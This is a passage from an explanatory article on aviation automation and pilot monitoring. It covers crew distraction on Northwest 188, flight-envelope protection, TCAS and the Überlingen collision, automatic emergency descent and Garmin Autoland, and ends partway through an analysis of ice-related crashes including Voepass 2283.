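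When the captain came back, the two pilots began discussing a confusing new system for requesting work schedules. Both opened laptops, which the airline prohibited on the flight deck, and the first officer started teaching the captain how to use the system. The captain later estimated that the conversation lasted about 15 minutes.

Meanwhile, the autopilot kept the aircraft level and on its route, giving the pilots no reason to look up. From 19:32, the airline sent at least eight text messages asking them to contact controllers, but these appeared on a screen without any sound. At about 20:01, the autopilot switched from following the route to holding a heading. The displays also showed at least nine messages about the aircraft's position as it neared Minneapolis. The pilots noticed none of this until a flight attendant called to ask when they would land.

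The controllers also had lapses. Two of them handed over to colleagues at a shift change without mentioning that the flight hadn't checked in, and almost 30 minutes passed before anyone identified it as out of contact. Controllers told the investigators that airliners lost radio contact several times a shift and usually regained it quickly. Pilots and controllers can both easily ignore a warning sign that is nearly always harmless.

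The NTSB gave the probable cause of the incident as the crew's failure to monitor after becoming distracted by conversation and activities unrelated to the flight. Using the laptops broke the airline's rules, but misconduct doesn't fully explain the lapse, because the pilots in Casner and Schooler's study also missed things, without laptops and with a researcher sitting behind them. Banning laptops removes one powerful distraction, but a crew can still get absorbed in conversation.

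### Errors and rescues

Official records list the pilots' lapses as the cause of incidents like this one. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), NASA researchers Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues note that analyses of accident data implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, and that people use this figure to argue for removing humans from the system. The researchers point out that the figure covers only flights that went wrong. If a pilot notices falling speed and adds thrust, the flight lands normally and no one investigates it.

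Pilots rarely report how they adapt to routine problems. The pilots the NASA team interviewed saw this as part of the job, and the reporting systems are meant for events that reduced safety. Even when a report describes a good decision, it can be overlooked because the usual categories tend to be based on how the flight turned out.

A working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers reviewed accidents, incidents and normal flights for the FAA. Its report, *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), found that pilots frequently reduce safety and operational risks and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. It also found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automation and hesitate to intervene. The group had plenty of data on failures, but very few sources recorded pilots or controllers overcoming a problem.

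Holbrook and colleagues cite the same group's figure that 20% of flights have an aircraft malfunction that requires the crew to intervene, and they add that the recovery is seamless in most cases. At that rate, a pilot who flies 20 times a month would deal with about four malfunctions in that time, so crews intervene more often than one might expect from Bainbridge's argument. But working through a checklist for a failed pump gives a pilot little practice for the rare failure that no checklist fits.

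Holbrook and colleagues put the risk of a fatal accident on a passenger jet at 2 in 10 million flights. If human error contributes to 80% of those accidents, 10 million flights produce roughly 1.6 fatal accidents involving human error. Those flights also produce 2 million malfunctions that need a pilot. Dividing the malfunctions by the accidents would show how many flights pilots save for each one they lose only if every malfunction would otherwise have ended in a fatal accident.

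| Share of malfunctions that would be fatal if no pilot acted | Fatal accidents pilots prevent | Fatal accidents involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 1.6 |

The result depends almost entirely on the first column, which can't be worked out from the 20% figure. Most malfunctions are probably minor, and a pilot who resets a faulty system hasn't necessarily saved anyone. The comparison also assumes that only a pilot could deal with each malfunction. Pilots handle many of them because engineers designed the aircraft that way, and a different design might handle some automatically.

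In other ways, the calculation understates the value of having pilots. It leaves out what they do when nothing has malfunctioned, such as turning away from a storm or questioning a mistaken clearance. And a machine would not have avoided every accident that involved human error. The evidence supports the claim that pilots prevent some accidents that never appear in the files, but it doesn't support any particular ratio of rescues to errors.

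By observing ordinary flights, airlines can learn about some of the recoveries that accident files miss. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits on the flight deck and records threats, errors and how the crew recover from them. But the observer starts recording when a threat or error appears, so the audit may miss a crew who slow down early and avoid trouble.

Recordings from the aircraft can fill part of that gap. In one case, the NASA team found a crew who had reset the selected speed in time to avoid being too fast at 1,000 feet. A conventional search would have missed this flight because it looks for aircraft that exceeded the speed limit. The recording doesn't show why the crew acted, so the researchers also needed interviews.

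A deviation from the planned flight path can look like skill or carelessness if the reason for it isn't known. Holbrook and colleagues describe an analysis in which only 12.4% of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports fully followed the published arrival path, both vertically and sideways. Some of the other crews may have made mistakes, but many were probably avoiding weather or following a controller's instruction.

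### Ways to improve monitoring

Airlines can't easily use accident rates to test a new monitoring procedure. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, with about one fatal accident in 10 million flights, the effect of a single change could take up to six years to show. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small studies that measure something else, such as missed callouts or sleepiness.

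Robert Sumwalt, who later sat on the NTSB's board, suggested in 2003 that airlines give pilots specific duties for monitoring a wider set of readings. The idea is sensible, but the pilots in Casner and Schooler's study already had a formal duty to call out altitudes and missed a quarter of those calls. Conversation may also help. In a 2006 study, Casner found that briefly discussing where the aircraft was and where it was going restored awareness that pilots had lost while using advanced navigation equipment. Those pilots were navigating under visual flight rules, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to an airline crew hours into a cruise.

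The PARC/CAST group also recommended that every airline adopt a clear policy that pilots are always responsible for the flight path, whatever the automation is doing. ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee, followed up with *Recommendation 16-10*, on the philosophy, policy and procedures for managing the flight path. Even with a written policy on who should monitor the display, that pilot's attention can still drift.

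**Scheduled checks.** A fuel check at a waypoint gives the pilot a set time to look and a number to expect. This fits Casner and Schooler's finding that pilots who had breaks between assigned altitudes kept 84% of their unrelated thoughts to those breaks, and missed few callouts as a result. They timed other work less well, and were about as likely to be busy when a callout was due as at any other time. Airlines could teach pilots to put off non-urgent tasks when a check is close, though a call from a controller often can't wait. Bainbridge's warning about logs still applies, because a pilot can write down the fuel figure without comparing it with the plan.

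Alerts can flag problems when pilots aren't monitoring, but they have to get the attention of someone who isn't looking at the displays. Northwest flight 188 is strong evidence against relying on silent text. The low-speed caution on Asiana flight 214 did make a sound, but it came too late. Adding more alerts also has drawbacks. Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing lights confuses operators, and pilots may ignore an alert that is often false.

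Some Boeing airliners also monitor the crew. If nobody touches certain controls or transmits on the radio for a set time, the aircraft displays a message that requires a response, and the alert becomes more urgent if none comes. This can detect a crew who have fallen asleep. It is less useful against daydreaming, because a pilot can press a button without checking the flight.

In **controlled rest**, one pilot takes a short, planned nap in their seat during a quiet part of the cruise while the other flies. Mark Rosekind and colleagues at NASA tested this on long-haul flights in the early 1990s. Pilots given a 40-minute rest period slept for about 26 minutes on average. They had fewer brief lapses into sleepiness towards the end of the flight, including the descent, than pilots who had no rest period. The evidence is stronger than for most of the other measures because the researchers compared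 two groups on real flights, but the groups were small and the aircraft carried three crew members.

A nap relieves sleepiness, so it wouldn't have helped the Northwest pilots, who both said they had stayed awake. European rules permit naps on the flight deck, known as controlled rest, but the FAA doesn't authorise them for US airlines. While one pilot naps, the other monitors alone, so airlines that allow controlled rest commonly have the cabin crew call the flight deck at set intervals.

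## Emergency actions already given to the machine

For a few emergencies, engineers and regulators have chosen the response in advance, and the aircraft either carries it out or gives the crew a command they must follow. Pilots can cancel most of these actions, but how easily they can do so depends on the system and the manufacturer.

### Envelope protection

If a pilot pulls the control column of an older airliner back far enough, the wing stalls. On a fly-by-wire Airbus with its systems working normally, a pilot can pull the sidestick all the way back and hold it there, and the aircraft still won't stall. The protection works in three steps:

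1. The computers compare the measured angle of attack with a threshold set below the stall.
2. Above that threshold, the position of the stick sets the angle of attack directly. Pulling fully back gives a maximum angle that is still short of the stall, and letting go brings the aircraft back to the threshold.
3. If the angle keeps rising, autothrust applies full power in most phases of flight, wherever the thrust levers are.

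Similar software stops the aircraft from banking beyond about 67 degrees or, with the flaps up, pulling more than 2.5 g (2.5 times normal gravity). The pilot can't override any of these limits with the stick. The pilot can remove the protection by switching off enough of the air-data computers, but Airbus intends that as a remedy for false sensor readings.

Boeing's 777 and 787 also have fly-by-wire protection, but the pilot can overpower it. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back towards level, and a pilot who wants a steeper turn has to hold the wheel against that force. Near the stall, the column becomes heavier to pull and then shakes, but a pilot who keeps pulling can still stall the aircraft.

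Airbus made the limit firm because, in its view, a pilot in an emergency has no time to find the edge of the envelope by feel. If a ground proximity warning sounds, an Airbus pilot can immediately pull the stick fully back, and the computers will keep the wing close to its maximum lift. A Boeing pilot has to pull until the column starts to shake and then hold it near that point, and can easily pull too little or too much.

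Boeing reasons that designers can't foresee every emergency, so the pilot should be able to risk damaging the aircraft to save it. China Airlines flight 006 supports this view. In 1985 the Boeing 747 rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew pulled out at about 5 g, twice its design limit. The pull damaged the tail, but everyone survived. Airbus's envelope protection would have prevented that pull. It might well also have stopped the roll that led to the dive, so the case doesn't settle which design is safer.

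Accident statistics don't settle the question either. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) credits envelope protection with helping to cut the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents by 90% compared with aircraft that aren't fly-by-wire. Other improvements to newer aircraft probably account for part of that drop. Comparing fly-by-wire aircraft with older ones also doesn't show whether a limit that pilots can overpower is safer than one they can't.

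Some failures remove the protection when a crew is busiest. Airbus now offers a software update that limits how far the nose can rise after such a failure, which delays a stall if a pilot keeps pulling back. At the start of 2026, 20% of the A320 family had the update and none of the A330s did.

### Collision avoidance

Air traffic controllers normally keep airliners apart. If they fail, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) gives the pilots a command. About once a second, it sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft. It works out each one's distance from the delay in the reply and reads its altitude from the reply itself. It then estimates

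time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

Two airliners meeting head-on can close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second, so at 8.75 nautical miles apart they are 35 seconds from meeting. At cruising altitude, TCAS gives a first warning at about 48 seconds, so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft and get ready. If the two will also pass too close vertically, it issues a resolution advisory at about 35 seconds. This is a spoken command, such as "climb, climb", and a vertical speed to fly.

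If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange data and pick opposite directions, so one crew climbs while the other descends. On many airliners, the pilot flying disconnects the autopilot and starts the manoeuvre by hand, ideally within five seconds. At a typical 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft climbs or descends about 700 feet by the time the two pass.

In 2009, Airbus introduced a version of TCAS on the A380 in which the autopilot flies the avoidance manoeuvre. When TCAS issues a command, the autopilot brings the aircraft to the required vertical speed, then levels it after the conflict. If the autopilot is off, the flight director shows the pilot what to fly. Airbus argues that automating the manoeuvre helps because startled crews sometimes react late, react too strongly or go the wrong way. The pilot can still disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand.

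Pilots can physically ignore TCAS whether or not the autopilot is on, but international rules require them to follow a resolution advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must do so even if a controller says the opposite, a requirement prompted by a collision.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for them was working two screens alone while his colleague took a break. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach him by phone.

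The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend, 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew obeyed. On the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, but the crew were already descending, and the controller then repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on the two planes.

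The controller's instruction would probably have kept the two aircraft apart if the 757 had stayed level, and the TCAS commands would have done so if both crews had followed them. The collision happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. A rule that lets each crew use its own judgement can't prevent this, since neither crew knows what the other will decide.

A fixed rule could have favoured the controller, but TCAS has advantages in the last 35 seconds. It updates about once a second, while a controller's long-range radar picture can be several seconds old. It also coordinates the two aircraft's manoeuvres automatically. The controller doesn't know what TCAS has commanded until a crew reports it, and the 757's crew managed to do that only 13 seconds before impact.

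Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found that the international rules on TCAS at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory. There had been a warning in January 2001, when a Japan Airlines 747 followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend while TCAS was commanding a climb. It narrowly missed another Japan Airlines jet, and about 100 people on board were hurt. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) stated explicitly that TCAS takes priority. Once a crew reports a resolution advisory, the controller now gives that aircraft no instructions that would change its path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

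### Automatic emergency descent

If an airliner loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, the pilots can think clearly without oxygen for roughly 30 to 60 seconds, and for less time at higher altitudes. They are trained to put on masks and descend. But lack of oxygen impairs judgement before it causes unconsciousness, so a pilot can lose the ability to respond without realising it.

This happened on Helios Airways flight 522 in 2005. The Boeing 737 never pressurised properly after take-off, the crew misread the warning and both pilots passed out. The autopilot climbed to the selected altitude and followed the stored route to Athens, where the aircraft circled until it ran out of fuel. All 121 people on board died. An automatic descent might have brought the aircraft down to breathable air while the pilots could still recover.

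The Airbus A350 can begin an emergency descent on its own if the cabin loses pressure and the pilots don't respond. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, describes the sequence. The aircraft alerts the crew and waits 15 seconds for them to react. If they don't, the autopilot starts a rapid descent to 10,000 feet, or to a safe height above the terrain if that is higher. If the aircraft was following its programmed route, it moves about three nautical miles to the right to avoid traffic below on the same track. It also transmits 7700, the transponder code for an emergency. A conscious pilot can take over by disconnecting the autopilot.

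Dassault, a French manufacturer of business jets, has had an automatic emergency descent system since 2013. It starts when the autopilot is on, the aircraft is above 30,000 feet and the air in the cabin is as thin as it would be at 9,700 feet. The aircraft turns 90 degrees to the left and descends to 15,000 feet.

An Airbus therefore moves right while a Dassault turns left, and the controller who has to move the traffic below out of the way may not know which way the aircraft will go. IFATCA points out that ICAO has no standard for these systems, and that the procedures for pilots vary by region. In Europe, a pilot should turn off the route before an emergency descent, while over the North Atlantic the pilot should descend midway between two of the organised tracks. Descending is almost always the right response, but the best direction to leave the route depends on where the aircraft is.

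### Emergency autoland on small aircraft

Bringing the aircraft down to breathable air doesn't help for long if nobody on board can land it. Garmin, an American avionics company, sells a system called Autoland that lands smaller aircraft automatically. A passenger can start it with a button. It can also start by itself if the pilot stops responding, the cabin loses pressure, or the autopilot has had to level the wings and stays in that mode too long.

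According to IFATCA, the system waits up to 10 seconds after somebody presses the button, or two minutes after an automatic trigger, so that a pilot can cancel it. It then broadcasts an emergency and looks for an airport within 200 nautical miles, taking account of weather, terrain, fuel and runways. It flies there, avoiding bad weather, and lands. A pilot can stop it at any time with the autopilot button or the red disconnect button.

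Garmin's Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, had left Aspen in Colorado with two pilots and no passengers. According to the operator's account in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025), the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. Both pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically. It selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed there.

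Neither pilot was incapacitated, although the system automatically radioed that they were. They left it on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had gone, the operator's chief executive explains in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. They also couldn't change any part of what the system was doing without cancelling it completely. They chose to monitor it and were ready to take over.

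This explanation is reasonable, but it comes from the company whose pilots were involved. The flight shows that Autoland can complete a real emergency landing, but one success doesn't establish how reliable it is, since a system that fails half the time could also succeed on its first use. The flight also doesn't show that the system saved anyone, because the two pilots were conscious and could probably have landed the aircraft themselves.

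*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still listed this as the only recorded real-world activation in October 2026. Autoland had partially activated in September 2024, when an object struck a Cirrus jet approaching Austin, Texas. IFATCA cites preliminary data showing that it activated twice, for 10 seconds each time. The pilot landed normally.

Walsh (2026) reports in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* that Autoland is available on more than 15 models, including piston aircraft, turboprops and, since 2026, twin-engined business jets. Many of these aircraft often fly with one pilot. If that pilot collapses, the alternative to Autoland is a passenger who can't fly, so even a system that failed one time in ten would save most of the people who needed it. On an airliner, the alternative is usually a second trained pilot, so Autoland is much less useful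 and a false activation is harder to justify. An airliner also needs a longer runway and carries far more people, and regulators demand stronger proof that its systems won't fail catastrophically.

### Airbus' tests of automatic diversion

Airbus has tested a similar system on a large airliner, the A350-1000, in its DragonFly project. FlightGlobal reports that flight tests began in July 2022. In one test, the crew simulated a pilot's sudden incapacitation over Limoges, on the way to Lyon, and the system took over and diverted the aircraft to Toulouse through real air traffic. According to Airbus (2023), the system planned the new path around terrain, weather and restricted airspace, and communicated with controllers and the airline's operations centre.

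The head of the project called the results promising but wouldn't explain how the aircraft detected incapacitation. That is a serious gap, because a pilot who is sitting still may be unconscious or just watching the autopilot. She said the aim was to help a crew of two, but Airbus is also a partner in a separate European project called SOLO. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes SOLO as preparing for single-pilot airliners within the next decade.

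Airbus' *Pioneering the future of flight* lists DragonFly among past projects. Its successor, Optimate, tested automated taxiing on an electric truck. Aerospace America reported that the truck logged 250 hours at three airports, but Airbus declined to share the initial results. Optimate is due to end with a fully automated gate-to-gate flight on an A350 test aircraft. Airbus (2026) said in June that its camera-based landing system was still in research and "far from commercial certification".

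Some of the remaining problems are outside the aircraft. IFATCA says current technology can't guarantee that an aircraft will detect an obstacle on the runway and go around, so controllers would have to keep the runway clear. SOLO simulations tested stopping other traffic when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles away, and one partner suggested 50. The project's advisory board also hasn't settled who is responsible for keeping other aircraft away from one that chooses its own path.

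### When it makes sense to delegate

An emergency action is a good candidate for automation if sensors can measure the trigger, people have little time to respond, one response is nearly always right, and the harm from a false alarm is tolerable. The four mechanisms meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Mechanism | Measurable trigger | Little time | One response nearly always right | Tolerable false alarms |
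|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope protection | Yes: angle of attack, bank, g | Yes: often a second or two | Yes: stop short of the limit | Usually, but a false reading can make it dangerous |
| Collision avoidance | Yes: distance, closing speed, altitude | Yes: about 35 seconds | Yes, if both crews comply | Usually: a few hundred feet of climb or descent |
| Automatic emergency descent | Yes: cabin pressure | Yes: often under a minute | Mostly: descend, but stay above terrain | Mostly, if controllers can clear the traffic below |
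| Emergency autoland | Partly: inactivity is indirect evidence | Not always: there may be fuel for hours | Only if nobody on board can fly | Mostly, because a conscious pilot can cancel it |

Envelope protection depends on sensors, which can fail. The Boeing 737 MAX had a different kind of system, but its automatic nose-down commands, based on false sensor readings, contributed to two crashes. Emergency autoland fits the conditions least well. It makes sense on small aircraft mainly because, if the pilot is incapacitated, there may be nobody else aboard who can land.

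The same conditions help explain why pilots, not computers, still shut down a burning engine. Sensors detect the fire and the correct response is usually clear, but the crew normally have time to climb to a safe height and check which engine is affected. If a computer shut down an engine on a false warning just after take-off, a twin-engined airliner would lose half its thrust at the stage of flight when thrust matters most.

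## Handling ice on the airframe

The claim that icing needs human control refers to two jobs. One is switching on the equipment that protects the wings, which some jets do automatically. The other is deciding to leave icing conditions by changing altitude or diverting, and taking over from the autopilot if the aircraft starts to handle badly. Pilots still make those decisions on airliners, and their record is mixed.

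### How ice spoils a wing

Water droplets in a cloud can stay liquid well below 0°C because they contain nothing to start them freezing. When a wing runs into these supercooled droplets, they freeze on its surface. The air carries most of the small ones around the wing, so those that hit it land close to the leading edge. Bigger drops have too much momentum to follow the air, so they strike further back or run back along the surface before they freeze.

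A rough layer of ice slows the air next to the wing, which increases drag. It also makes the air break away from the upper surface at a smaller angle of attack, so the wing stalls earlier and its maximum lift is lower. Ice on the propellers reduces thrust. The weight of the ice usually matters less than its shape, and a thin layer with the texture of coarse sandpaper can be dangerous even if it looks harmless from the flight deck.

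ATR, a European manufacturer of turboprop airliners, grades icing by how fast it builds up. According to CENIPA, Brazil's accident investigation centre, ATR's manual defines icing as light if a centimetre of ice takes 15 to 60 minutes to form and severe if it takes less than five minutes. In severe icing, ice builds up faster than the aircraft's equipment can deal with, so the pilots' only remedy is to fly out of the icing conditions.

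### Protection equipment

Anti-icing equipment stops ice from forming, usually with heat, while de-icing equipment removes ice that has formed. Many large jets pipe hot air from the engines through the leading edges of their wings. Turboprop engines have less hot air to spare, so turboprops generally use boots, rubber sheets along the leading edge that inflate and crack the ice off.

The ATR 72 uses both methods. Throughout the flight, electric heaters protect the windshield and sensors, including airspeed probes like those that iced over at the start of the Air France flight 447 accident. In icing conditions, the crew also switch on heaters for the propellers and for parts of the control surfaces. If ice starts to build up, they switch on the boots on the wings, tail and engine intakes.

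An electronic detector under the left wing alerts the crew when ice is forming. CENIPA explains that its sensor vibrates at a known frequency, which changes when ice sticks to it. The detector then heats the sensor for seven seconds to clear it and starts a new 60-second check. If it finds no new ice during the check, the alert turns off. Slow icing can go undetected because the heat may keep clearing the sensor while ice stays on the wing. The pilots can also check a probe outside the captain's window, which collects ice before the rest of the aircraft does and loses it last.

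On the Boeing 777 and 787, ice detectors can switch on the engine and wing ice protection in flight without any action from the pilots. This job is easy to automate because a sensor can detect ice and a false alarm mostly just wastes some fuel. The crew still have to notice if the protection fails or can't keep up with the ice.

### The crew's task

The ATR 72 has a minimum speed for flight in icing conditions with the flaps up, which depends on the aircraft's weight. Pilots mark this speed on the airspeed indicator with a movable pointer called the icing bug. The speeds below assume the bug is set at 165 knots, as it was on the accident flight described later.

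1. **Anticipate.** Before departure, the crew check the forecast against the state of the aircraft. An ATR 72 with broken boots may fly, but not into known or forecast icing. In flight, they expect ice in cloud or rain when the air is at 5°C or colder.
2. **Detect.** They watch the probe, the side windows, the ice detector and the airspeed. If ice covers much of an unheated side window, or the aircraft can't stay above 175 knots, the icing is severe.
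3. **Switch on protection.** The heaters come first, then the boots once ice is building up.
4. **Hold a minimum speed.** This is 165 knots in icing conditions, 175 once ice is building up, 180 if the boots have failed and 195 in severe icing.
5. **Leave.** If the boots fail or the icing is severe, the crew must get out of it. In severe icing, they set maximum continuous power, start a descent after checking the terrain, and tell the controller.
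6. **Disconnect the autopilot.** The severe-icing checklist requires this too, and tells the pilot to grip the control column firmly first in case it moves suddenly.

Steps 2 and 3 are mostly measurement and switching. Step 5 is harder to automate because the best way out may be down, up, sideways or back, depending on the cloud and what else is nearby. The reason for step 6 is that an autopilot, though it normally makes flying easier, can hide the effects of the ice.

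### How an autopilot hides ice

When ice slows the aircraft, an autopilot holding altitude raises the nose to maintain lift, and the higher angle of attack adds more drag. Autothrust can compensate by increasing power until the engines reach their limit. The ATR 72-500 has no autothrust, so its speed keeps falling unless the pilots add power.

The autopilot also adjusts the trim, small surfaces that hold the elevator in its new position. If one wing carries more ice, the autopilot turns the control wheel against the resulting roll. A pilot flying by hand would feel both corrections as a growing pull on the controls. With the autopilot on, the altitude and heading stay steady, and the main signs of ice are a falling speed and a rising nose. The autopilot disconnects near the stall or when it can no longer hold the bank, leaving the pilots with an aircraft that is slow, badly trimmed and close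 to its limit.

The crash of American Eagle flight 4184 on 31 October 1994 drew attention to this danger. The ATR 72 was circling near Roselawn, Indiana, waiting to land at Chicago, with the autopilot on and the boots operating. According to the NTSB, the plane was flying through drizzle and raindrops much larger than those used to certify it, and a ridge of ice formed on the wing behind the boots. The crew had extended the flaps partway, which lowered the nose. When they retracted the flaps during a descent, the angle of attack rose and the airflow separated from the wing behind the ridge.

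The ATR's ailerons have no hydraulic power, so air loads can move them. Normal airflow pushes a deflected aileron back towards neutral, but the separated flow pulled it further away. The NTSB calls this an aileron hinge moment reversal. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft rolled sharply right and crashed, killing all 68 people on board.

The NTSB placed much of the responsibility on ATR for not telling airlines enough about how ice could affect the ailerons, and on the French and American authorities for not properly overseeing the aircraft's icing safety. An alert pilot could have left the icing earlier, but the crew lacked information they needed to see how dangerous the hold was. ATR later enlarged the boots and changed the ailerons. In 1996, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manuals of many turboprops with boots and unpowered ailerons. The revised manuals described the visible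 signs of severe icing, required crews to leave it, and banned use of the autopilot once those signs appeared.

Comair flight 3272 crashed near Monroe, Michigan, on 9 January 1997, less than a year after those orders, killing all 29 people on board. This time the ice was probably a thin, rough layer, and the crew may not have seen it. The Embraer EMB-120 was approaching Detroit at 4,000 feet and slowing to 150 knots at the controller's request. The autopilot was holding a left turn and moving the control wheel further and further to the right to keep the bank from steepening. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft rolled almost upside down within seconds.

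The NTSB concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force on the control wheel and acted. This is the best evidence for the claim that icing needs human control, though it rests on a judgement about what the crew would have noticed. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB put more weight on the rules. The FAA hadn't set adequate icing standards or ensured that crews had adequate minimum speeds, and Comair's pilots hadn't received a procedure for using the de-icing boots early. Many pilots then believed they should let some ice build up first, because boots inflated too early might stretch the ice into a shell and then inflate beneath it without breaking it. The NTSB found no good evidence that this happens with modern boots.

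### What the rules require now

For decades, American and European regulators certified aircraft for clouds with a typical droplet diameter of up to 50 microns, or a twentieth of a millimetre. Appendix C of each side's design rules sets out these conditions. Freezing drizzle and freezing rain contain larger drops, so an aircraft could meet the standard without proof that it could handle the kind of icing that brought down flight 4184.

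In 2014, twenty years after the Roselawn crash, the FAA adopted a standard for these large drops, called Appendix O. EASA adopted one in 2015. A manufacturer can show that the aircraft can fly safely in all or some of these conditions, or only that the crew can recognise them and get out safely. The American rule covers new designs that weigh less than 60,000 pounds or have flight controls that air loads can move. The European rule covers new large aeroplanes more broadly. Neither rule required manufacturers to recertify aircraft already in service.

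Other changes dealt with the problems on the Comair flight. From 2007, the FAA required manufacturers to show that new designs could fly adequately and give adequate stall warning with ice on the wings. In 2009, it also required a reliable way to know when to switch on the ice protection, and in 2011 it applied a similar requirement to airliners under 60,000 pounds that were already flying. If an aircraft has a certified primary ice detector, the rules let either the automatic system or the crew switch on the protection.

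US and European rules leave the decision to get out of icing to people rather than a machine. US airline rules forbid a flight from continuing if the captain or the dispatcher thinks the icing might make it unsafe. European rules require the commander to leave icing worse than the aircraft is certified for "without delay", by changing level or route, and to declare an emergency if necessary.

### Voepass flight 2283

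On 9 August 2024, an ATR 72-500 operated by Voepass, a Brazilian regional airline, stalled at 17,000 feet and crashed in Vinhedo, killing all 62 people on board. Sensors had detected ice on the airframe, and a computer had warned the crew that it was affecting the plane's speed. CENIPA's final report, published in July 2026, reconstructs the accident from the flight data and voice recorders.

The de-icing boots had been failing since the night before. Different crews had seen the fault over three earlier flights, but nobody had entered it in the technical log. The mechanics had no written report to act on, and nobody applied the restriction that bars an aircraft with broken boots from flying into forecast icing. The accident crew's forecast included severe icing between 12,000 and 21,000 feet, and their planned altitude was near the middle of that layer.

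The aircraft's performance monitor was designed for this situation. It estimates drag from flight and engine data, compares it with the drag of a clean aircraft, and has three levels of alert:

- **Cruise speed low:** a blue message with no sound, when drag is at least 10% above normal and speed at least 10 knots below the expected value.
- **Degraded performance:** an amber message with a chime, when drag is up by at least 22% and speed down by at least 20 knots, or when drag is up by 28% and speed down by 15 knots.
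- **Increase speed:** a flashing amber message with a chime, when drag is up by at least 22% and the aircraft has slowed to within 10 knots of its minimum icing speed.

Times in the table are in UTC, three hours ahead of local time. The autopilot was on from shortly after take-off until 16:21:09.

| Time | Aircraft and alerts | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 15:14:56 | Ice detector alerts in the climb, at about 13,000 feet | Switch on the boots seven seconds later |
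| 15:15:42 | Boot fault, with a chime | Captain says the system has failed; crew switch it off |
| 15:16:09 | Climb continues | First officer says the fault isn't in the log and they would have to fly at 11,000 feet to avoid ice; no recorded reply |
| About 15:22 | Autopilot levels off and holds 17,000 feet | Leave the boots off |
| 15:24:57 to 16:01:42 | Seven "cruise speed low" messages, at 188 to 196 knots | No recorded comment |
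| 16:11 to 16:17 | Ice detector alerts again after about 41 minutes without detecting ice | First officer says he forgot the boots; captain says everything is on; boots stay off |
| 16:17:41 | Ice detector has just alerted for the third time in this period | Switch on the boots |
| 16:18:42 | Eighth "cruise speed low" at 191 knots; drag up 16.5% | First officer is talking to the company, captain is preparing the arrival |
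| 16:18:58 | Boot fault, with a chime | Switch off the boots nine seconds later |
| 16:19:28 | "Degraded performance" at 185 knots; drag up 27% | Are on the radio, agreeing to wait for descent clearance; captain then resumes the approach briefing |
| 16:20:04 | Speed still falling | First officer mentions "quite a lot of ice" and switches on the boots; captain says they don't work |
| 16:20:49 | Autopilot starts a right turn at 171 knots | Have accepted a new route and a further wait of about two minutes to descend |
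| 16:20:57 | "Increase speed" at 171 knots; drag up 44% | Switch off the boots four seconds later |
| 16:21:09 | Stick shaker starts; autopilot disconnects | Have just increased power; don't push the column forward |

The lift equation shows what the autopilot was doing in the last few minutes. If the weight and air density stay the same, a wing in level flight needs a lift coefficient proportional to 1/V². Between the last "cruise speed low" message and the "increase speed" alert, the speed fell from 191 to 171 knots:

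(191 ÷ 171)² ≈ 1.25

The wing therefore needed a lift coefficient about 25% higher to hold the same altitude. CENIPA's *Preliminary Report* gave the later speed as 169 knots, which makes the increase 28%.

The turn added to this. A banked wing directs part of its lift sideways, so the plane needs 1/cos(bank angle) times as much lift to hold altitude. The autopilot's target was 27 degrees of bank, but it overshot to 32, where that factor is 1.18. Multiplying 1.25 by 1.18 gives 1.47, so the wing needed a lift coefficient about 47% higher than it had less than two and a half minutes earlier, and more as the speed dropped further. The autopilot kept raising the nose to reach it, but the iced wing could no longer produce as much lift as a clean one.

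At an angle of attack of 11.2 degrees, the stick shaker went off and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The autopilot had been using the ailerons to hold the right turn. When it disconnected, the aircraft rolled left so fast that the descending wing met the air at a steeper angle and stalled. The bank reached 52 degrees.

Both pilots then pulled back on their columns, although the stall procedure is to push forward. CENIPA suggests that they may have been reacting instinctively to the nose dropping below the horizon. When the stick pusher activated to lower the nose, the first officer pulled against it hard enough to separate the two halves of the elevator. The rudder then moved abruptly, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and the aircraft rolled right to 94 degrees before entering a spin. The investigators judged recovery impossible from 16:21:22 onward, 13 seconds after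 the autopilot disconnected.

### Why the warnings didn't work

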